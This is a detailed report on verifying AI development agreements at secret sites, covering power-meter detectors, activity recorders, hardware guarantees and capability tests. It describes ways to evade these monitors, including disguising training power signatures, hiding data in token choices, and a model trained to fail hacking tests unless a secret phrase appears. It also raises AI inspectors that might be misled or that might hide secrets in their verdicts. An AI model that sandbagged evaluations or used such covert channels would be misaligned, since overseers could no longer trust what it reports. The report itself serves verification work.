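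Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 such people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is over 99 percent. With 50, it is about 39 percent. If clearances and the threat of prison cut each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the figures fall to about 39 percent for 500 people and 5 percent for 50. Colleagues influence one another, so the true chances could be higher or lower, but a small cleared team is clearly much safer for a cheating state than a large commercial laboratory.

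Interviews face the same obstacle. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may question staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests that inspectors for an AI agreement could do the same, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing the interview to prevent abuse. At an intelligence agency, that official would also discourage candor. An employee could refuse most questions on legitimate grounds, so inspectors could infer little from her silence. Lie detectors are unlikely to change this, because the CIA and the National Security Agency already polygraph their staff, and scientists have not established that such tests are reliable for screening.

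To make it easier for whistleblowers to speak up, Scher recommends secure, anonymous channels, asylum for them and their families, and financial rewards. The model for the rewards is a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States that break an AI agreement may pay no fine, so the parties would need another way to fund the rewards. Large rewards might also attract false reports, which would cast unfounded suspicion on the inspected state.

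Baker and colleagues favor narrow reports that are not made public. For a classified site, the parties could list a few facts that staff may lawfully disclose to the verifier, such as whether anyone has trained a model above the threshold. An employee could then report a violation without revealing the intercepts or the targets. Each state would have to change its secrecy laws to permit this, and its staff would have to trust that the new laws would protect them.

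Leaders could help by ordering their officials to report violations. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA Director James Schlesinger instructed all employees to tell him about any activities outside the agency's legal charter. A president who gave a similar order about AI training would make it riskier to organize a secret project without approval from above. The order would be less effective against a project the president had approved.

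These safeguards also depend on a secret project needing many people. Scher expects AI systems to take over much or perhaps all of the research, and notes that a covert project would then need chips but few or no human experts. The only witnesses might be the technicians who keep the data center running, and they might not know what the chips are being used for.

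## Can power measurements tell permitted use from forbidden training?

A power meter can probably detect the usual way of training a large model, but it can't reliably measure how much computing the chips have done. Most of the evidence dates from the second half of 2026, and the study closest to a verifier's situation uses simulated data.

### Why both sides might accept a meter

An inspected state may find a power meter easier to accept than most instruments because the meter isn't connected to the network, so it can't read or copy data such as intercepts or a model's parameters. The verifier clamps a sensor around a cable that feeds the building or a rack, and the sensor records the current several times a second. The verifier owns the meter and seals it against tampering, and so doesn't have to trust the operator's chips or staff.

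AI chips also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine such counters once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip and told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. About 3 percent of the readings from other work set off false alarms, and accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads. These results hold only if the counter readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the software could forge the readings. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether anyone can build hardware that prevents this. An intelligence agency would also have to let a rival's monitoring software run on its secret network, whereas a meter needs no software there.

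### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train one model, each chip works on its own share of the data, then they all combine their results before the next step can begin. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and other engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that the chips need much more power while they compute than while they communicate. Because they all switch between the two at the same moment, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with every step.

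Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a mathematical model of this cycle from published measurements. In their model, the cycle repeats between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops by about 30 percent for the rest. The drop can be much steeper on a single chip. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80 percent almost instantly. For a cluster of 100,000 H100s, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 66.7 megawatts, slightly more than the power supply of the National Security Agency's Utah Data Center.

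*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found rhythmic power fluctuations at every scale when fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model, and they became more pronounced with each increase in the number of machines. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) report in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that Meta found site-wide power swings at a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 Nvidia chips whenever most of the chips worked on a single pre-training job.

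Inference does not synchronize power use across servers in this way, because each server answers requests as they arrive. According to *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the chips shift rapidly between reading prompts, which takes a lot of power; writing answers, which takes less; and idling. The timing depends on the users. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), a briefing for data center operators, likewise finds that inference does not produce the repeated site-wide fluctuations that training does.

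### Tracking the rhythm from outside

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that uses readings from a power meter at the edge of a site. Real training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. The detector therefore relies on a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone whose pitch drifts.

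The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping stretches of 16 seconds each. For each stretch it calculates how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for the path through these frequencies, one per stretch, that gives the highest score:

V = (ΣL − m) / 36

L is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at the chosen frequency to the typical power in that stretch, and m is the number of 1/16-hertz steps by which the path moves up or down. A path that stays on a bright line scores well even if the line drifts slowly. During inference, the search finds only scattered noise, and a path loses points each time it jumps from one bright spot to the next. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

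The detector caught all simulated training when the rhythm was fairly steady and 96 percent when it drifted most, with the threshold set to cause false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows without a hidden run. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately. The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. If each reading averages a full second, the high and low parts of a one-second cycle cancel out, and detection falls to 32 percent. Commercial equipment can easily meet these requirements, but a utility's billing meter cannot, because it typically records a total only every 15 minutes.

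A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per window would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the number of false alarms by combining evidence across windows. They compare each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows without a hidden run, and define p as the share of simulated windows that score at least as high. They multiply the values of 1/(2√p) for successive windows and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A middling score shrinks the product by about 30 percent, while a score in the top 1 percent multiplies it by at least five, so five such scores in a row are enough for an alarm. If the site does only its declared work, the chance that the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent.

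They also tested eight kinds of concealment at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 of them, the detector still caught at least 95 percent of five-minute windows. The most effective concealment hid 73 percent of windows, but within a day the combined test caught 87 percent of the runs that used it. It also increased the compute needed to reach the same training result by 93 percent. Another version needed 267 percent more compute, and the test caught all of those runs within six hours.

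Watching for longer would not help much with the 13 percent of runs that escaped detection, since almost all of them looked so much like inference that the product did not tend to grow. The extra compute might not deter a government either. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, nearly doubling the compute would set a cheater back about seven months. The estimates of extra compute come from a model with 30 million parameters, and Kimpson and colleagues don't know whether they hold for a frontier model.

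The simulation is the main reason for caution. Its training signal follows Ko and Zhu's model, which draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference signal themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Better data are starting to appear. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides real power readings from fine-tuning and inference, taken ten times a second, but they come from individual chips, and testing the detector requires readings from a whole site.

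### A hundred sites for a year

Suppose a verifier monitors 100 sites, starts a new test at each one every day, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per test. Even if every site complies, it will get about 37 false alarms a year (100 × 365 × 0.001). In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the detector raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent. At that rate, the 100 sites would produce about 55 false alarms a year, though statistical uncertainty means the true number could be anywhere from 18 to 160.

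The verifier could let each test run on instead of restarting daily, but the product shrinks with every reading from permitted use. After six months of only permitted use, it would be so small that even blatant training would take more than a week to raise it to 1,000.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common violations are. If five of the 100 sites were training secretly with the best concealment, there would be four or five alarms on the first day, and about 98 percent of alarms would be real. A site with no alarm would have only a 0.7 percent chance of being in violation. But if one site a year began a forbidden run, only about one alarm in 38 would be real. A state that responded to each alarm with sabotage, as it might be tempted to under MAIM, would hit a compliant site roughly every ten days.

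The same rate looks tolerable if an alarm leads only to questions, which each site's operators would have to answer about once every three years. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation.

In practice, false alarms would probably be concentrated at certain sites. The detector responds to any steady cycle in its frequency range, including cycles produced by harmless work. Kimpson and colleagues give the example of inference in large batches, where the chips repeat the same calculations and transfers in step. An agency that translates a backlog of intercepts overnight might set off the alarm night after night, and a second meter would only repeat the error. The agency could clear itself by showing what it was running, but it wants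 to keep that secret.

### How much computing can a meter rule out?

Many agreements would allow some training, such as fine-tuning below a limit, so the verifier also needs to know how much computing took place. The verifier could estimate this by dividing the total energy used by the energy per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) show in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this works poorly because the energy per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format and partly on the values in the calculation. Even when the verifier knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the figure varied by a factor of two. A site's energy use may therefore match its declaration even if the declared work used less energy per operation than assumed and the site spent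 the rest on undeclared computing.

They express this uncertainty as β, the largest amount of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out, divided by the amount the chip could do in the same time at full speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the chip might have done hidden work worth half its full capacity. The upper bound on β is the smaller of two quantities:

h × (r₁ − r₀) / c + b and (1 − h) × g

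The first limit comes from energy. Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, c is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and b allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The second limit comes from time, because hidden work has to fit into the capacity that remains. The variable g is how much faster hidden operations can run than declared ones.

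The worst case on the A100 occurs when the declared work uses 42 percent of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, also 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

This worst case assumes that everything the verifier can't see favors the cheater at once, which may be impossible in practice. In an actual test, an adversarial schedule hid work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. The true figure for the A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 unless the verifier learns more. The table applies these values to a hall of 10,000 H100s only as an illustration, since Kimpson and colleagues measured single A100s and have no formula for a whole site.

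| What the verifier knows or assumes, row by row | β | Time to hide 10²⁴ operations | Time to hide 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and declared number format: worst case | 1.16 | 1 day | 101 days |
| Energy and declared number format: shown in a test | 0.41 | 3 days | 9 months |
| Also the chip's clock speed, and the energy the declared work uses when the verifier re-runs it | 0.34 | 3 days | 11 months |
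| Also that hidden work resembles real language-model computing | 0.071 | 16 days | 4.5 years |
| Also that the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 20 days | 5.4 years |

Under the strictest draft limit, an operator could hide a violation in this hall within three weeks, even in the best case. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, energy readings could be useful at a site of this size, but only if the verifier could justify the assumptions in the lower rows. If the verifier doesn't know the chips' clock speed, β stays at about 1 and re-running the declared work helps little. No method for reading the clock speed independently is ready for use.

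Recognizing a kind of work from power measurements is easier than counting operations, because a count relies on total energy, which leaves out the timing. Second-by-second readings of a household's electricity use would show the washing machine's cycle, which can't be seen in the total on the bill. An operator can also change the energy used per operation with little effect on the work, but the timing pattern is harder to change because it comes from the need to keep thousands of chips synchronized.

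A power meter is therefore better suited to verifying a ban on all training in certain halls than a cap on the amount of training. If operators may fine-tune models on secret data in a hall, as the Pentagon wants, the detector will pick up that fine-tuning too, and the verifier will have to work out how large it was from the energy readings.

### Probes on single chips

Sensors closer to the chip give a clearer signal. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. When they disguised training, the detection rate ranged from 48 to 100 percent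 for disguises new to the software. An additional test raised the lowest rate to 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Using the same type of chip, Kimpson recorded the permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, instead of teaching it to recognize training. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained disguised training. It also caught all 188 training episodes that he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

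The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. Even this rate would be too high if a verifier treated each chip separately at a large site, because 10,000 probes would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should cause.

The approach also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. A corrupt recording can make the software miss hidden training without raising an alarm. An omitted task is easier to notice, because the software usually raises constant alarms. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording and later check that the software still reacts to known training. Kimpson found that software using a single day's recording flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days, so inspectors would have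 to return several times. They might also have to start again with every new model, and the Pentagon replaced the main model on its classified networks within about half a year.

| Study | Sensor | Tested on | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own counters | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% in the hardest cases |
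| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on a chip's supply | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–100%, or at least 98% with the additional test |
| Kimpson | Probe on a chip's supply | One H200 | 100% of windows | At least 99.9% of windows |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham | Meter for a whole site | Simulation | At least 96% of five-minute windows | At least 87% of runs within a day |

### When the grid wants the signal gone

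Electricity companies regard training as a hazard because its large, regular swings in power use can destabilize a grid. The organization that oversees grid reliability in North America has warned of a "high impact" risk from these swings, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. The organization plans to write reliability standards for data centers and other large loads by the end of 2026, and they could take effect in 2027.

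The industry is already smoothing swings in power draw. Nvidia has built controls for this into its GB200 chips, and *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that would use batteries in each rack to spread sudden changes over thirty seconds or more. Ardestani and colleagues report that smoothing software on Meta's cluster removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3 percent. A meter at the edge of that site would not have detected the training, even though nobody meant to hide it.

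Power smoothing undermines the finding that concealing training takes substantial resources. Kimpson and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not simulate equipment that flattens the load entirely. Where batteries do the smoothing, the verifier can place a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Meta's software runs on the chips, so a meter anywhere on the cable would record a load that is already smoothed. Neither probe study tested this kind of smoothing.

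An agreement could restrict power smoothing at the sites it monitors. A hall of 10,000 H100s would cause swings of about 7 megawatts, which many grids could presumably absorb. Restricting smoothing would be harder at a site ten times as large, where grid regulators may legally require it.

### What the meter would give away

A power meter can reveal secrets even though it reads no data. Inference runs when users send requests, so a site's power use shows when its users are busy. If an agency's data hall usually draws little power at night but runs at full load at three one morning, a rival may guess that an operation is under way. Over several months, the readings could show how the agency responds to a crisis and when it last added chips.

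Finer measurements can reveal the content of the work being done. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its parameters and even users' text. A meter that takes a few readings a second for an entire building captures far less detail than a probe on a single chip. An intelligence agency therefore has the most reason to refuse the verifier's most accurate sensors.

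The site-wide detector has an advantage here because it doesn't need data on how busy the site is. It uses only fluctuations between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second and compares each frequency with the others in the same 16 seconds, so the slow rise and fall over a day doesn't affect the score. A sealed meter could discard the raw readings and report only whether the day's test raised an alarm, but both states would have to trust the device. If the agency doesn't trust it, it may want to flatten its power use to protect its secrets, which would also remove the signal the verifier needs.

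### Training without a steady beat

The detector assumes that training repeats a cycle at least once every three seconds or so. A large model can easily take longer. Suppose a developer updates a model with 100 billion active parameters after every 16 million tokens. Each step takes 6 × 100 billion × 16 million, or about 10¹⁹, operations, which 10,000 H100s at half their peak speed finish in about two seconds. With a model four times as large, a step takes almost eight seconds. The chips also exchange data within each step, which may produce faster rhythms that a meter can pick up. If they don't, the verifier has to search lower frequencies, which requires analyzing longer stretches of readings.

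Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize because much of it is inference. In the earlier example, where the model learned from only the best of sixteen attempts, training made up about 16 percent of the operations. In the simulations, the detector found training that made up 20 percent of a site's load, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test smaller shares. They also simulated continuous training, whereas reinforcement learning may alternate between writing attempts and learning from them. The closest real measurement is Kimpson's single-chip test, in which the hidden training episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. That result is encouraging, but a probe on one chip doesn't have to separate that chip's signal from thousands of others.

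Asynchronous training could remove the common rhythm. Groups of chips work at their own pace and share results without waiting for one another, so their rises and falls in power use tend to cancel out at the site's meter. Kimpson and colleagues exclude such training from their claims. Today's largest runs are mostly synchronous, but developers could switch for ordinary engineering reasons, such as keeping fast chips from waiting for slow ones. A verifier with only a meter at the edge of the site would then have to rely on total energy, which by itself is a poor measure of how much computing took place.

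## Can a secret workload be shown to comply without being revealed?

In principle, a state could show that secret work on its chips complies with a rule while revealing little else about it. Some of the necessary equipment is on sale, but other parts exist only as designs, and researchers have yet to solve several problems. These methods would supplement power meters. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, a meter can't confirm that an operator ran the work it declared, so the verifier also needs evidence from the computation itself.

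### One check, step by step

Take again the intelligence agency with 10,000 H100s, which declares that its hall only runs a finished model to translate intercepts.

The agency first locks in its account by making what cryptographers call a commitment. It puts its model, code and data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the file. The agency gives the verifier the fingerprints and keeps the files. If it later presents a different model or an altered record, the fingerprints won't match.

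While the hall is running, a recorder on the cables leading out of it takes a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves, including what goes to the analysts' own screens. The agency stores the intercepts and translations, and the verifier receives only the fingerprints and their timestamps.

The verifier then picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the agency must bring the files behind them to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and runs the chips, so it can trust their results. The agency controls the room around them. It searches the operators when they leave, checks what their screens show, and blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal cage. The cluster runs the declared model on the same intercepts. If the new translations have the same fingerprints, the records are genuine and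 the cluster reports a pass.

The sample can be small. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96 percent of the time, however much work the hall does. This figure comes from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a design for the recorder. At 1,000 tokens each, 3,200 translations come to 3.2 million tokens. At the paper's assumed rate of 2,000 tokens a second per chip, the whole hall produces 3.2 million tokens in a sixth of a second, and a trusted cluster of ten chips could repeat the work in under three minutes.

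False records matter because they can free up chips. The agency could translate with a smaller model than it declared and use the saved chip time for training. A re-run would expose this because the declared model would produce different translations.

A re-run can't expose work that the agency leaves out of its records. To find it, the verifier must still compare the declared work with the hall's capacity. A tenth of the hall could exceed the strictest proposed limit within weeks, so the verifier would have to estimate the hall's achievable speed with an error well below 10 percent. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the open problems. They think checks from outside the chips suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

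### When a re-run misleads

An honest agency can fail the check because of rounding. Computers round the results of most calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips that work in parallel don't always add in the same order. If this changes even one word of a translation, the fingerprint changes too. The agency can avoid most of these mismatches by recording every random choice the software makes, grouping requests the same way in the re-run, and using whole-number arithmetic. Cankaya and colleagues also point to software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2026 that makes a frontier model's output exactly repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed.

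The verifier also needs the same type of chip as the agency, or a faithful imitation of it. A Chinese agency might use Huawei's chips, which an American verifier would suspect of containing a hidden function that falsifies the re-run. The verifier could imitate the chips in software on its own machines, but an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation. The job of under three minutes would then take more than two weeks.

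Training is harder to check than translation. The agency would save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and the verifier would repeat the training between a few neighboring pairs. A cheat could join the start of a harmless run to the end of a forbidden one. If that left one false interval in 1,000, a verifier who repeated 50 would have a 5 percent chance of finding it. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every interval, such as a search for sudden jumps in the parameters. A cheat might also submit "training" code that just copies a finished model out of the supposed training data.

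One defense is to make the agency start from random parameters and present the data in a random order, which defeats any trick that depends on an arranged sequence. Researchers have tested such defenses only in limited experiments, and Baker and colleagues warn that cheats may find new attacks. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it trains, as in much reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap for classified networks, where reinforcement learning is a more likely way to get past a low limit than training from scratch.

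The agency could also inflate its declared work to hide idle chips. It might claim to have translated the same intercepts twice, or pad the declared code with calculations that don't affect the result and then never run them. The verifier can easily look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues consider the useless calculations harder to detect.

### A recorder that neither side has to trust

The agency may reasonably suspect that the recorder copies intercepts, and the verifier may reasonably suspect that the agency has rigged it to miss something. The design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 uses no processor that both sides have to trust.

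Their device first removes places where the agency could hide a message. The sender of a network packet can freely choose some of its settings, and one of these, the port number, can carry about 15 bits per connection. The device overwrites these settings with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate them, each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a signal.

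A processor that the verifier trusts then computes the fingerprints and sends them out along an optical fiber. A splitter, a passive component that divides the light in two, gives the agency a copy. The agency can calculate what the fingerprints should be and check the copy against them to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The agency's equipment evens out the timing of the fingerprints before they leave, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment hasn't changed the fingerprints themselves.

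Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, so most of their figures are estimates. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100,000. Others have built equipment that cleans traffic at the higher speed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a site with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of output a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

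The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. If re-runs are allowed to differ slightly from the original output, an operator can hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token by choosing between nearly equivalent words. With 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the agency's hall, which has a twentieth as many chips, leaking a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each would take about nine days. Making the output exactly repeatable would close this channel. An operator could also leak data by faking hardware failures, but only at about a kilobit a day, even at the larger site.

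The recorder is meant to stop an operator from secretly removing the results of forbidden work, but it doesn't prevent the work itself. An agency could train a model in the hall, leave it there and have it look for weaknesses in a rival's power grid. The results might fit in a few lines. Cankaya and colleagues accept that hidden work with very small outputs requires other checks, such as taps inside the cluster.

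### Other ways to collect the evidence

Taps inside the cluster would record samples of the data that servers or individual chips exchange. The taps could detect training directly, because updates to the model would pass through them. But tapping individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the cluster. Taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less. Even between servers, a single tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say that proving from those samples that the cluster ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem.

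The chips could also keep the records. Many already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software. Some have Confidential Computing, which isolates a program and its data even from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement of what ran. Both features are in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets outsiders verify which versions of a model its operator has approved, and notes that Anthropic has published a similar approach.

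Commercial customers mainly need protection from the company that runs the servers. In an agreement between rivals, the party that might cheat owns the building and can open the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the existing features don't protect a chip from physical attack. Their record against other attacks is mixed. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

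A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts a separate security processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations, sign records or block forbidden work. Opening the enclosure erases its keys and can permanently disable the chip. The security processor can be much simpler than the AI chip, which makes it easier to inspect.

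*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers how rivals could come to trust such a device. They could design it together and justify every choice, because a subtle weakness is hard to find afterward. People have suspected the National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards. Alternatively, each side could supply one of two security processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If 1,000 devices had been doctored, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. But a single rack of 72 Rubin chips could break the strictest proposed limit, and with only 72 doctored devices, the chance would fall to 7 percent.

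A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of hardware. It certifies that a computation produced a stated result and reveals nothing else about the computation. The verifier can check the proof on its own computer, without sending any equipment. But the proof takes a long time to create. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes existing methods as too computationally demanding for commercial use and relies on commitments and random checks instead.

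*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work of proving by covering only changes to a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model fixed. Proving each training step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on, and a laptop checked the proof in about 8 milliseconds. If each step covers 2,048 tokens, fine-tuning on a billion tokens of secret reports would require at least 95 days of proving on one such machine, which could be practical for an agency that used several. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a system that certifies the outcome of training instead of every step. It handles a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed for one step of a much smaller one, although the benchmark used artificial numbers as inputs. Even if these proofs become much faster, a valid proof for one permitted job does not rule out a forbidden job on the same chips.

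The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for MAIM could work inside the trusted cluster. Ordinary test software can catch only the tricks its developers anticipated. Human inspectors can follow up a suspicion, but they remember the secrets they have seen. An AI inspector could follow up too, and its operators could erase its memory afterward. In 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI would be capable and reliable enough. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so trust may now be the larger problem. The verifier would worry that the agency had planted text in its records to mislead the inspector, and the agency would worry that the verifier had trained the inspector to hide secrets in its verdicts.

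| Method | What both sides have to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | The trusted cluster and the room around it | Limited experiments |
| Recorder at the edge of the site | The optical parts, and that data has no other way out | Design and software simulation |
| Taps inside the cluster | The taps and the software that interprets their data | Analysis unsolved |
| Security features in chips | The chips' designer and manufacturer | In commercial use, but not secure enough against a state |
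| FlexHEG | The enclosure, the security processor and the factory | Needs research and development |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the software | Demonstrated for small fine-tuning jobs |
| AI inspectors | The inspector's training and the computer it runs on | Proposal |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. It groups six of them under verification, and only physical inspection is fully deployable now. Remote checks that build on commercial security features could be ready soon. Proofs of training, FlexHEG and any chip features meant to withstand attacks by a state still need research and development. The least mature mechanism would require signatures from several governments before a large training run could start. The survey cites an estimate that meters built into AI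 chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

The survey also argues that the hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, not prevent it. A state's laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but doing so to thousands would be too expensive. This argument is good for a limit that takes thousands of chips to break, but much weaker for a limit that one rack could break. The survey considers a backdoor added at the factory more dangerous, since it would affect every chip in a production run.

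### Testing what a secret model can do

A capability threshold requires a test of the model. Suppose the parties agree that no model may score above a certain level on a test of cyberattack skills. The agency loads its model into the trusted cluster, and the verifier loads encrypted questions. A program that both sides have read puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted such tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, using Confidential Computing. Anthropic cooperated in the pilot, but a rival state might not.

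If the questions leak, the agency can train its next model to get exactly those questions wrong. The program therefore has to keep the questions secret from the agency, but then the agency can't be sure that they are really a test. One might prompt a model trained on intercepts to name a source. Baker and colleagues propose having the program limit what the test can do. The test could put questions to the model but not read its parameters, and the answers would never leave the cluster.

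The agency might also present the wrong model. To prevent this, the verifier can compare the tested model's fingerprint with the fingerprint the agency committed to, and use the tested model to re-run some of the hall's recorded work. The verifier also has to check the code, because a program could send dangerous questions to a weaker model and everything else to the real one. Each new model would need a new test, so an agency that trained a separate version for each of its compartments might need a hundred tests.

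Fingerprints and re-runs don't help if the agency presents the right model but has trained it to do badly on tests. For example, the model might fail every question about hacking unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. The verifier could briefly fine-tune a copy on similar problems inside the cluster, which might bring out the hidden ability. It could also treat a very low score as suspicious if it came from a model trained with an enormous amount of compute. Neither method would be conclusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that the science of testing models is young, and that some important properties may remain impossible to verify even if the security problems are solved.

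### What changes inside a classified site

An intelligence agency's security officers would object first to the foreign equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use identical devices with simple, published designs. The agency could scan every device before installing it and take some apart. These precautions should expose crude spying tools but may miss subtle ones, and the engineering work to make the precautions reliable has barely begun. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, sensitive sites could have more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas, but the agency would then have more equipment to vet.

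Re-runs also require the agency to keep its secret inputs, so systems that delete each exchange when the session ends would have to stop doing so. An archive of every question analysts asked would be a valuable target for spies. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owners of the data keep it themselves, encrypted, perhaps for only a few days. The verifier could also choose fingerprints at random soon after the work, and the agency could then delete the files whose fingerprints were not chosen. The verifier must not choose while the work is still running, because the agency could then adjust its behavior to influence the sample. If files are kept only briefly, those that could prove a violation would be gone by the time a whistleblower reported it a month later.

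The fingerprints can reveal secrets to someone who guesses the text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a rival with one specialized chip could recover any meaningful passage shorter than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend fingerprinting longer passages. Longer passages may not protect intercepted messages, because the rival wrote some of them and already has the full text. If the rival found the fingerprint of its own telegram in the records, it would know that the agency had read it. To find a match, the rival would also have to guess everything recorded with the telegram, such as the exact time. Adding a secret random number to each record would make finding a match practically impossible, but the agency could then hide messages in the numbers, so the design would need a further safeguard.

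Even a pass-or-fail verdict can leak information. One verdict a day adds up to only 365 bits a year, about as much as 45 letters of text, but a single bit can answer a question. If the verifier's software secretly issued a fail whenever the intercepts mentioned a certain ambassador, the rival could learn from one verdict whether the agency was listening to him. The agency can guard against this by reading the software beforehand, just as a country hosting nuclear inspectors would want to examine a device that shows only a pass or a fail. But the more of the test the agency can read, the more easily it can cheat. If a result is unclear, the verifier may ask for more detail, and Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes could be enough to reveal an algorithm or some of the data.

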